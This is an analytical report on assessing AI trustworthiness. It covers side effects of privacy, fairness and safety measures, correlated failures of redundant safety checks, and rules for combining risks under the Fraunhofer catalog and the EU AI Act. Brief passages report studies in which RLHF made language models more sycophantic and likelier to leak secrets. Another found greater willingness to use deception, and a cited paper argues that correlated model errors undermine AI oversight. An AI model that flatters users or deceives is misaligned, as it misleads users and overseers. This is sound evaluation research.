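- Adversarial training had little effect on attribute inference in census data. The attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6 to 60.6 percent for race and from 65.1 to 67.4 percent for sex, which is below the 5 points that Waheed and colleagues treat as meaningful. In a set of face images, accuracy for race rose from 67 to 72 percent at one training setting and fell back to 68 at a stronger one.
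- Adversarial training often made stolen copies more faithful to the original. On the face images, agreement between copy and original rose from 88 to almost 100 percent as the training became stronger. The original's own accuracy fell from 81 to 66 percent over the same range, so the thief got a better copy of a worse model.
- Outlier removal did not meaningfully affect model theft. When Waheed and colleagues discarded 40 percent of the census records, the model's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 77.6 percent, but a stolen copy still agreed with it 99 percent of the time.

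The framework had tentatively suggested that adversarial training would reduce attribute inference, and the experiment gives no support for this.

### Language models

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, applied two versions of this training to four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The data consisted of about 100,000 comparisons of how helpful and harmless answers were. They then tested five properties:

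| Property | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral actions | 31% better |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% worse |
| Answering factual questions correctly | 25% worse |
| Keeping personal information secret | 12% worse |
| Avoiding toxic language | Almost no change |

Li and colleagues suggest that the training makes models more inclined to agree with the user, which would explain the increase in stereotypes. This tendency might also explain some of the apparent moral progress. In the stereotype test, the model answers whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement, so "yes" is always the bad answer. The morality test describes a wrong action and the model answers whether it is immoral, so "yes" is always the good answer. A model that answered "yes" more often would do worse on the first test and better on the second, even if its grasp of morality had not changed.

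In the privacy test, a user told the model a secret, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked what the secret was. Leaks increased mainly during the part of training that used comparisons between answers, probably because people tend to prefer answers that do what the user has just asked.

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested measures aimed at particular risks, unlike RLHF, which has broad aims. They applied six measures, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to each of three small language models. They also examined 14 models that other researchers had treated and released. They compared each treated model with its untreated version on risks the measure was not meant to address.

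| Models | Comparisons | Another risk rose | Another risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 treated by Meng and colleagues | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

In the study's own 18 models, side effects were almost as likely to help as to harm. This supports the suspicion that the published literature on classifiers makes side effects look more harmful than they are. The direction depended on the type of measure. Fairness measures raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8, while safety measures raised them in 9 and lowered them in 17.

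The effect on safety also depended on the model. One privacy measure, called NPO, makes a model forget selected information. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, it increased the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 37 to 50 percent. NPO reduced this risk by 12 percent in a larger Llama model and by 16 percent in a Gemma model. Another method of forgetting reduced it by 8 percent in the small Llama model. A developer therefore cannot predict a measure's effect on safety just from knowing that it is a privacy measure.

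Some side effects appeared only under a demanding test. For example, one safety measure did not change how often a Mistral model answered direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues gave the model a few real names and email addresses as examples and tried to extract others from the training data, it leaked 60 percent more than before the measure was applied.

General scores can also miss changes in a model's behavior. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that generates hypotheses about such changes and checks them. In one case, scores on standard personality tests moved by only about 0.015 on average, but the procedure confirmed an average of 41 hypotheses on a single set of tests. The side effects it found included advertising, occasional hate speech and a greater willingness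 to use deception as a tool.

### Whether better methods make the side effects disappear

There is some evidence that these effects come from clumsy training or unusual settings. The effect of fairness training on data reconstruction disappeared with 20 columns, and adversarial training barely affected attribute inference in the census data. Adversarial training also harms privacy less when there is more training data.

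The statistics of Meng and colleagues also leave some doubt. They ran each pair of models five times, which captures random variation in the models' answers but not any variation from repeating the training. With 166 comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, about eight would look significant by chance if no measure had any side effects. Some statistically significant changes were tiny, such as a 2 percent increase in agreement with stereotypes.

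However, chance cannot explain 128 significant results out of 166, and severe damage to the models is unlikely to explain them either. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in the 18 models that Meng and colleagues treated themselves. At least one risk rose in 13 of the 14 models released by others.

To test whether any further training would have had the same effect, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a risk had risen and gave the untreated models a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems instead.

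| Measure and affected risk | Change after the measure | Change after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy measure, harmful requests | +35% | −6% |
| Fairness measure, judgement of privacy (smaller Llama) | +36% | +10% |
| Fairness measure, judgement of privacy (larger Llama) | +20% | −13% |
| Fairness measure, harmful requests | +56% | +20% |

The mathematics training lowered the risk in two cases and raised it in the other two by roughly a third as much as the measure did. Further training may therefore account for part of some side effects, but it does not fully explain any of these four.

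Better methods can reduce the harm. Meng and colleagues looked for neurons (small computing units in the model) where a change that lowered one risk would raise another. They found between 52 and 165 in each of five cases, kept the associated parameters fixed, and applied the measure again until it met its original target. In the least successful case, this removed 35 percent of the unwanted increase in the other risk. In the most successful case, that risk fell below its level before any treatment.

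The result supports the skeptic's view that many side effects are avoidable. But Meng and colleagues could choose the right neurons only because they had already measured the side effect and knew which two risks were in conflict. A developer who tests a measure only against its intended risk has no reason to look for those neurons.

Developers can also put the measure outside the model. A filter that blocks certain answers, or a stop function in a car, does not change what the model has memorized, so it cannot cause this kind of side effect. It can still cause others, such as blocking harmless answers or stopping the car when nobody is in the way.

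### Documenting harm to another dimension

Poretschkin and colleagues note that a measure in one dimension may increase the risk in another, possibly one with a higher protection requirement. In one of their examples, greater transparency gives attackers information they can use to plan a more effective attack. In another, a fairness requirement conflicts with high accuracy because the real-world test data are unfair by the chosen definition.

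The developer records such conflicts in the summary of the dimension, and the final assessment across all dimensions has to take them into account.

Suppose the developer of the patient-letter software uses differential privacy. This is a data protection measure, so the developer would mention in the data protection summary [DP-S] that it may make the software less accurate, especially for letters in rare formats, and easier to fool. Both effects concern reliability. If the rare formats are common among one group of patients, the lower accuracy also concerns fairness.

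As with the query limit, the entry should include figures as well as a warning. The developer should test the software with and without differential privacy and report the results for each group. The entry should also give the privacy budget, because a stricter budget is likely to reduce accuracy more.

The obligation also depends on the developer knowing what to look for. In the catalog's entries for individual measures, the developer mostly has to explain how the measure helps to meet the criteria of its own risk area, which can be done without testing any other risk. The table of known side effects by Duddu and colleagues can help the developer decide which extra tests to run first. Since the direction of a side effect can change from one model to another, the developer has to run these tests on the version that will go into service and repeat them after retraining.

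## When measures fail together

Developers often add a second measure in case the first fails, but it helps only if it works when the first does not. The functional safety chapter of the Fraunhofer catalog covers cases where detection in the AI component and safety measures in the embedding complement each other. The developer must document that tests of the two correlate only weakly, so that the risk of a joint failure is manageable [S-R-FS-OA]. The catalog does not specify how weak the correlation must be or how to measure it.

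The car with the pedestrian detector already has a domain check in the AI component. Suppose its embedding also has a distance check, which compares the detector's output with readings from a separate distance sensor, much as in one of the catalog's examples [S-R-FS-ME-06]. Both checks should warn of dangerous inputs, which here are those where the detector overlooks someone. A warning from either check triggers the stop function.

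### How correlation changes the result

Let p be the share of dangerous inputs that each check misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If the checks fail independently, r is 0. If they always miss the same inputs, r is 1. The share that both miss is:

joint misses = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The term p² is the share that both checks would miss if they failed independently. The excess over p² can be at most p − p², because the checks cannot jointly miss more than each misses alone. The correlation r is the fraction of this maximum that occurs.

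With p at 1 percent, each check misses 100 of 10,000 dangerous inputs:

| Correlation r | Dangerous inputs both checks miss, per 10,000 | Chance that one check misses an input the other has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 51% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two measures that each miss 1% of cases makes joint misses about 11 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. The effect is larger for more reliable measures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that a pair of systems gets most of the benefit of independence only if the correlation is about as small as each system's failure rate. If each system fails once in a million cases, both fail together about once in 100 million cases when the correlation is 0.01, compared with once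 in a trillion if they were independent.

When the checks have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The rate at which two measures both miss can never exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10 and 5 percent. The joint error rate is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 5 percent if they are not.

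### Counting one measure twice

Because the rule lets developers document a measure once and refer to it elsewhere, an assessor can also mistakenly count the same measure twice. Suppose the developer describes the domain check under reliability, and the functional safety chapter refers to that description. An assessor who reads "detects unfamiliar scenes, misses 1 percent" in both chapters may multiply the two miss rates to get 1 in 10,000. The car has only one domain check, so r is 1 and the correct figure is 1 in 100.

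A measure can rightly be credited in several risk areas. The noisy training images, for example, reduce both errors on corrupted input and the recognition gap for children. But a measure should not be credited twice against the same accident. To avoid this, an assessor can list the identifier of every measure that should prevent each type of accident and delete duplicates. The assessor also has to compare what the measures consist of, because two entries with different identifiers may describe the same piece of software.

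### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers in the nuclear, oil and chemical industries have dealt with this problem for decades. When several components fail for the same reason, they call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the term still has no generally accepted definition. The nuclear industry's definition covers two or more components that fail at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. The definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, includes only joint failures that cause the whole system to fail.

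A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor, according to *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The root cause is the basic reason for the failure, such as sand in an oil pipe. The coupling factor exposes several components to that cause, as when two similar valves sit in the same pipe. In the car, the root cause could be fog and the coupling factor a camera that supplies both checks. Two checks can also have a coupling factor that isn't visible on the vehicle, such as shared training images or one engineer's misunderstanding of what counts as a pedestrian.

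The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If β is 10 percent and each of two components fails 1 percent of the time, the pair fails about 10.8 times in 10,000:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081

This is almost the same as the result for a correlation of 0.1, so for rare failures β and r are nearly interchangeable.

Hauge and colleagues checked the beta factors in use against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For seven groups of safety equipment, such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, they proposed values of 11 to 20 percent, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. The value for shutdown valves rose from 5 to 12 percent. If each valve in a pair fails 1 percent of the time, that increase would more than double their joint failures. They conclude that earlier calculations may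 have been too optimistic. AI developers have no comparable maintenance record for estimating beta factors, and the values for valves are little guide to software.

In one incident in the report, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. A single hydraulic unit powered them all, and its lines probably still contained air after a recent overhaul. Hauge and colleagues recommend counting such a unit as a separate source of failure in the calculation. The car's two checks likewise both depend on its stop function. If that function fails once in 1,000 uses, the whole system will fail at least that often, even if the two checks are completely independent of each other.

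### When a second layer earns credit

Layer of protection analysis, a method common in the chemical industry, explicitly requires protection layers to be independent. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies this frequency by the probability that each layer fails when needed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists independence first among seven core attributes of a protection layer.

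*Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) explains that layers earn no credit unless they are independent of one another and of whatever started the event. Independence from the initiating cause is easy to overlook in AI systems. If the detector misses a pedestrian because its training data contained no snow, a domain check trained on the same data may not recognize snow reliably either. The check's miss rate, measured on ordinary images, would then understate how often it fails when the car needs it.

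The consultancy Primatech also gives a layer no credit if the conditions that disabled another layer can disable it too. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many real safeguards. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent, which have separate components but share a supply of electricity, compressed air or cooling water.

Suppose a fleet of cars meets 1,000 dangerous inputs a year. If the assessor treats the two checks as independent, both are expected to miss 0.1 of these inputs a year. If the assessor credits only one check, the expected number is 10. With a correlation of 0.1, the true figure is about 1.1. Assuming independence is therefore too optimistic, and giving the second check no credit is too pessimistic, as the 2015 article on protection layers also concludes. Partial credit is more accurate, but only if someone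 can justify the correlation value.

### Evidence that AI models make the same mistakes

If both layers use AI models, there is good reason to expect their failures to be substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another.

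| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

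The leaderboard percentages show how often two models agree when both are wrong, while r depends on how often both are wrong, so the percentages are not values of r. Two models could rarely fail on the same question and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they did.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured r in pairs of small neural networks that classified images. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the network's architecture barely affected the correlation. With separate images, different architectures and different starting values, each network misread about 10 percent of the letters. By the formula, about 6.5 percent of the letters were misread by both networks, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent. A special training method could reduce the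 average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

Larger groups have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

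9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some sentences are ambiguous, but differences in difficulty, judged by how much the people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The reason models fail together hardly matters for a safety calculation, because a pedestrian who is hard for every model to recognize is still in danger.

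Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9 percent of the false statements in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8 percent in pairs from the same family, and this difference reversed when the verdicts were read another way.

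A check with a lower correlation can still increase joint misses if it misses more inputs on its own. Suppose the car's developer replaces the distance check with one that halves the correlation from 0.1 to 0.05 but misses 3 percent of dangerous inputs instead of 1 percent. Under the formula, joint misses rise slightly, from 10.9 to 11.5 per 10,000. A developer therefore has to compare joint misses rather than choose the check with the lowest correlation.

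All these experiments compare AI models with one another, so they do not show how strongly a domain check correlates with a conventional check that uses a different sensor. Such a conventional check may fail for quite different reasons. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, giving the networks views of the same object from different directions reduced the correlation more than the other methods did, but the networks' errors were still not independent.

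### Three or more measures

When a system has more than two measures, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 of 100 dangerous inputs, and each pair has exactly one miss in common, as independence predicts. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. If all three pairs have the same missed input in common, the system fails on 1 input in 100. If each pair has a different one in common, the three checks never fail together.

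*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and gives an example from 67 language models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent estimate is rough because there were so few joint failures, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

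When a system has many safeguards, the estimated chance that they all fail together can depend more on the assumption about shared causes than on anything else. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together in one case out of 10 billion if they are independent, and in one case out of ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also assessed seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended, and judged that RLHF and two others that are easy to add to current training methods share almost all their conditions for failure. This is an exploratory judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives developers specific shared causes to investigate.

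### Testing for rare joint failures

A practical objection to the strict reading of the Fraunhofer rule is that no feasible test can show that the correlation is weak if joint failures are very rare. Gottschalk and colleagues support this objection with figures for automated driving. By their most favorable estimate, directly demonstrating that AI perception is sufficiently safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labeled images. Using two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million, because the developer could test each one against a much less demanding target. A correlation of just 0.01 would raise the number to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough for 52 million images to suffice would itself take roughly as many images as the direct test.

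The objection is correct for claims close to full independence, even in the much smaller example of the car. If a test produces no joint misses, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of inputs. To show that both checks miss the same input in fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous inputs, the developer would need to test 30,000 of them with no joint misses. An independent pair would average three joint misses in a test of that size and would pass only about one time in 20.

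A developer can support a weaker claim with a test of 2,750 dangerous inputs. The domain check will miss about 28 of them. If the distance check catches all of those, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 11 in 10,000 dangerous inputs get past both checks, a limit that corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between their misses. Two checks that miss inputs independently would pass this test about three times out of four.

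Disproving independence takes even less data. In 2,000 dangerous inputs, two independent checks would produce 0.2 joint misses on average. Three or more would occur by chance only about once in 900 such tests, so finding three is strong evidence of a shared cause.

These calculations require results from both checks on the same inputs. The catalog's requirement that the "tests" correlate weakly could lead a developer to test the checks on different images, which would make it impossible to count the inputs that both miss. Other parts of the catalog make this mistake less likely by requiring developers to include the relevant scenarios from the tests of detection in the AI component when they test the car's responses to errors [S-R-FS-ME-09, S-R-FS-ME-11].

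However, when both checks are tested on the same scenarios, any gap in the list affects both. If nobody thought of snow when drawing up the list, neither check has been tested in snow, and the measured correlation doesn't cover those conditions. The same problem arises if the developer reuses the reliability test data for functional safety, which the catalog permits with a justification [S-R-FS-CR-02]. A separate team can reduce this danger by collecting further scenarios without looking at the original list. Artificial scenarios also have to resemble real ones, since a simulation may reproduce fog's effect on a camera but omit its effect on the distance sensor.

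Testers can check for some shared causes of failure without large samples. They can cover the camera, cut a power supply or give both checks a faulty calibration file, and see whether both fail. Gorbett and colleagues describe another shortcut for language models that judge statements. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, both have made an error, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. Counting these contradictions gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because the program cannot distinguish two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

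If the developer can't collect enough dangerous inputs to set a useful limit on how often both checks miss the same input, it can safely record the miss rate of the better check alone, which is 1 in 100 for the car.

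## From separate risk areas to an overall judgement

An assessment under the Fraunhofer catalog can produce up to 19 findings, one for each risk area. The company that wants to use the system, or the assessor who has to sign the report, needs one overall judgement of the system. Shared measures make that judgement harder, because a change that improves the finding in one area may worsen it in another.

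### The catalog's final rules

Under the procedure of Poretschkin and colleagues, the developer summarises each dimension, including the gaps found in its risk areas. If the dimension has a medium or high protection requirement, the developer also classifies its combined residual risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The classification depends partly on the protection requirement, so a gap that is negligible in a robot vacuum cleaner may be unacceptable in a car.

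A final set of rules, [AT], turns the classifications into a verdict:

| Residual risks in the dimensions rated medium or high | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable in at least one dimension | Not trustworthy |
| Unacceptable in none, but non-negligible in at least one, and a conflict between dimensions does not explain why | Should not be classified as trustworthy |
| Unacceptable in none, but non-negligible in at least one, and hardly avoidable conflicts explain every such risk | May be trustworthy, if the developer justifies the priorities |
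| Negligible in every dimension | Trustworthy |

These rules are stricter than the word "acceptable" suggests. A non-negligible risk counts against the system unless removing it would make another dimension worse. If the risk remains only because a better camera was too expensive, the system should not get a positive verdict, even though no risk was found to be unacceptable.

Suppose the software for sorting patient letters rates high for data protection and medium for reliability. Training it with differential privacy makes the risk to patients' data negligible but causes extra mistakes with letters in rare formats, which the developer classifies as a non-negligible but acceptable risk. Training without it would avoid many of these mistakes but weaken privacy. The higher rating for data protection is a good reason to put privacy first in this conflict.

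An assessor still has to ask whether the conflict can be avoided. For example, a clerk who is already allowed to read the letters could check the ones in rare formats. That would reduce the mistakes without exposing more patient information, so the developer could no longer call the remaining risk unavoidable.

The rules work less well for risks that no known method can remove. A detector may miss people who are almost completely hidden, whatever the developer does about fairness or privacy. The car could drive at walking pace, but that would trade usefulness for safety, and usefulness is not one of the six dimensions. Read literally, [AT] allows a positive verdict here only if the risk is negligible. A developer therefore has a reason to call it negligible, and the catalog sets no numerical boundary between the classes to prevent this, so readers need the explanation behind each classification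 as well as the verdict.

### Conflicts in a credit-scoring system

Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate conflicts between dimensions with the example of software that assesses whether loan applicants are creditworthy. The first conflict arises when the developer chooses the input data. More information about applicants usually makes the predictions more accurate, but data protection favors collecting less, and fairness requires that sensitive characteristics not influence the decision.

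The definition of fairness can also conflict with accuracy. Under statistical parity, the software has to approve the same share of applicants in every group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 80 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay. Perfect predictions would lead to 80 approvals in A and 60 in B. If the lender approves 70 in each group instead, it turns away at least 10 people in A who would have repaid and lends to at least 10 in B who will not:

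(80 − 70) + (70 − 60) = 20 wrong decisions in 200

Any other common number from 60 to 80 gives the same minimum of 20, and numbers outside that range give more. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the model is.

This loss is unavoidable only if the lender has chosen statistical parity. Another common definition of fairness requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and perfect predictions satisfy it because all of those people get a loan. The repayment records may also be unfair. If people in group B used to get loans on worse terms, some may have defaulted because of those terms, and accuracy measured against the records is then a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. An assessor who applies [AT] should ask why the lender chose its definition before accepting that the loss is unavoidable.

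Conflicts also arise from the choice of model and from human supervision. The most accurate model may be one that even experts cannot interpret. Poretschkin and colleagues consider that a lender may, after careful thought, accept weaker performance in return for an interpretable model, because lending is sensitive. Letting staff intervene in the software's decisions provides human supervision, but an attacker can use the same controls to manipulate the results.

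Discrimination would harm the lender's customers and could also damage its reputation. Poretschkin and colleagues want organizations to set up a process for balancing such conflicts, with an internal authority that confirms the outcome of the evaluation and takes responsibility for the remaining risks. They also want the process to consider all key stakeholders, which is important here because the lender profits from some of the risks that its customers bear.

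### How twelve frameworks combine risks

A 2024 comparison in the journal *AI and Ethics* examined how twelve frameworks, including the Fraunhofer catalog, combine separate risks into an overall result. The researchers used an OECD database to find countries with at least five laws or other official policies on new technologies, and reviewed those countries' entries. They also searched earlier surveys and the websites of the main EU institutions. They kept only frameworks that give at least some guidance on combining risks, and excluded company frameworks, purely academic proposals and bare lists of principles.

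They compared four features:

| Feature | What the researchers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Notion of risk | Whether benefits count, and how much risk is tolerable | Only NIST's framework includes positive effects in its notion of risk. Low and high tolerance are equally common. |
| Application context | Whether the way of combining risks depends on the use | It does in frameworks with only general guidance, but not in those with complete rules. |
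| Quantification | Whether the framework encourages numbers | Half give guidance on scoring some risks. Four use only qualitative scales. |
| Guidance on combining risks | Whether there are specific rules | Four have a rule for calculating the overall result. |

The German Data Ethics Commission's "criticality pyramid" and an Alan Turing Institute framework on human rights, democracy and the rule of law both take the worst result in any dimension as the overall result. The VCIO model, named after its levels of values, criteria, indicators and observables, uses an average. The fourth framework adds some sets of scores and subtracts others. None of the four adjusts the weights of the dimensions to how the system is used.

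The researchers looked for frameworks that deal with combining risks, yet two thirds of the ones they found had no rule for calculating the combined result. The share with such a rule is probably lower among AI frameworks in general.

The existing calculations are also less exact than they look, because most of the scores are someone's judgement on a verbal scale. In one framework, "little to no impact" on people's rights scores 1 point and "moderate" impact scores 2. Adding these points assumes that two negligible impacts are as bad as one moderate impact, although the scale only ranks them. Taking the worst result avoids this assumption, but "moderate" must still mean about as much in data protection as in safety.

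The researchers recommend that ethical, legal and domain experts decide in advance how much each dimension matters for each kind of use, while standard lists of technical failures and tests apply across many uses. A developer who departed from the experts' weights would have to justify it. The catalog's protection requirements already provide a rough version of these weights. Setting them in advance also helps because a developer who has seen the test results could choose weights that favor the finished system.

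### Weighted sums and limits

The table of measures and risks for the pedestrian detector shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose the developer of a car with none of these measures can add either the noisy and occluded training images or the stop function. The catalog would require the stop function regardless, but this example ignores that rule.

The three risks have different units, so the developer first converts each reduction into a percentage of the starting value. The training images, for instance, lower errors on corrupted input from 80 to 40 per 1,000, a reduction of 50 percent. The score of a measure is then the weighted sum of its three reductions:

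score = w₁ × reduction in errors + w₂ × reduction in the gap for children + w₃ × reduction in accidents

The weights add up to 1. The last two columns show the scores with equal weights and with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

| Measure | Errors on corrupted input | Worse recognition of children | Accidents after a malfunction | Equal weights | 90% weight on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
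| Training images | 50% | 33% | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| Stop function | 0% | 0% | 40% | 13% | 36% |

If all three risks have equal weight, the training images are the better choice by a wide margin. The stop function becomes the better choice once accidents have more than about 81 percent of the total weight, assuming the other two risks share the rest equally.

Such a high weight can be defended. Errors on corrupted input matter largely because they can lead to collisions, so when the training images reduce both, the sum counts part of the benefit twice. Any scoring scheme with overlapping risk areas has this problem. The developer can reduce the double counting by giving less weight to a risk that matters mainly as a cause of another.

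Adding the original numbers without converting them would be worse. The accident figures are in collisions per 10 million kilometers, so the total would be 40 + 10 + 6 = 56 for the training images and 8 for the stop function. If the developer counted collisions per billion kilometers instead, the totals would be 40 + 10 + 600 = 650 for the training images and 800 for the stop function. The developer would then choose the stop function, although both measures work as before. Percentages avoid this problem, but halving a small risk then counts as much as halving a large one, unless the weights correct for it.

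A rule with limits works differently, because it looks at what remains of each risk. Suppose each of the three dimensions concerned has an upper limit:

| Measure | Reliability: errors on corrupted input (limit 50) | Fairness: gap for children (limit 25) | Safety: collisions (limit 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| Stop function | 80 | 30 | 12 |

The training images pass, while the stop function fails on reliability and fairness. Changing the weights cannot alter this result, because fewer accidents cannot compensate for poor recognition of children. If the safety limit were 13, neither measure would be enough alone, and the developer would have to use both. If the stop function still prevented 40 percent of the remaining collisions, their number would fall from 14 to 8.4.

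Limits also have weaknesses. A design with a gap of 26 fails while one with a gap of 25 passes, although the difference hardly matters to anyone on the street. When two designs both pass, the limits provide no basis for choosing between them. Sometimes no design passes, because every available measure that brings one risk below its limit pushes another risk above its own. The experiments with privacy and fairness measures suggest that this can happen in practice.

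The two methods can be combined by using limits to exclude some designs and a weighted sum to rank the rest. The catalog takes a similar approach but without the weighted sum. An unacceptable risk in any examined dimension rules out a positive verdict, and conflicts among smaller risks require written reasons.

### Harm to individuals and rights

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski (2023) raises a more fundamental objection than one about the choice of weights. She argues that people who regulate AI as a risk tend to think in quantities and totals. But nobody can properly quantify the violation of a fundamental right. And when regulators add up risks, they make trade-offs for society as a whole and may neglect harm to individuals and compensation for it.

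Suppose a lender's new model corrects 40 wrongful refusals but wrongly refuses 10 other applicants because of their ethnic origin. There are 30 fewer wrongful refusals in total, so the new model scores better if each one counts equally. But the 10 applicants have still been discriminated against, and the loans to 40 other people don't help them. Giving discrimination a higher weight could change the score, but someone would then have to decide how many ordinary mistakes are as bad as one refusal on ethnic grounds.

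In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski writes that risk regulation seems a good fit for AI in many ways, because AI often causes harm on a large scale and victims may struggle to prove in court what caused it. But she is concerned that it brings problems already known from other fields, including a lack of ways for the public and affected people to take part. She points to further tools such as conditional licensing, design mandates and liability. Liability would matter most to the 10 applicants, since a court could compensate them whatever happened to the total.

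According to the comparison in *AI and Ethics*, it may be impossible to bring every risk down to the same low level when measures conflict, so somebody has to decide which risks come first. A lender that chooses statistical parity, for example, has put equal approval rates across groups above accuracy, whether or not it writes down a weight. If the priority is in writing, applicants and regulators can at least dispute it.

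This reply argues convincingly that some risks must be ranked, but it does not justify adding up all of them. A developer can rule out certain harms completely, rank only the others, and report the effect on each group alongside the total. The catalog does not calculate a total, so the objection applies to it less strongly than to a framework that averages scores. The objection still applies in part, because the developer classifies the residual risks of each dimension together, and a summary that calls the fairness risks negligible can hide serious harm to a few people.

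### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page shows no marked amendments to the article.

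The fourth paragraph requires providers to give "due consideration" to the "effects and possible interaction" of applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems together, in order to reduce risks more effectively and strike an appropriate balance. For the lender, this could mean checking whether the controls that let staff override a decision, which support human oversight, also weaken cybersecurity. The paragraph prescribes no method or order of priority.

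Under the fifth paragraph, both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be acceptable. "Hazard" here means much the same as "risk source", for example outdated records or confusion between two people with the same name. Suppose a lender accepts at most 5 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications from any one hazard and at most 15 overall, and that each refusal has only one cause:

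| Wrongful refusals from five hazards | Total | Each hazard acceptable? | Overall risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 13 | No | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

The risk from each hazard must be acceptable even if the total is low, and the total must also be acceptable because small risks can add up. The overall risk may be higher than the separate figures indicate if several measures can fail together. The Act sets no numerical limits for these risks, but providers must test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, which makes it harder to change a limit after a disappointing result.

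A developer who has used the catalog cannot copy its results directly into this scheme, because the catalog classifies dimensions, and one dimension may contain several hazards. A hazard such as outdated records can also affect reliability, fairness and data protection at once, so the developer has to gather its effects from different chapters.

The article also ranks types of measures. Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they should add controls where appropriate, and give the organizations that use the system information and, if necessary, training.

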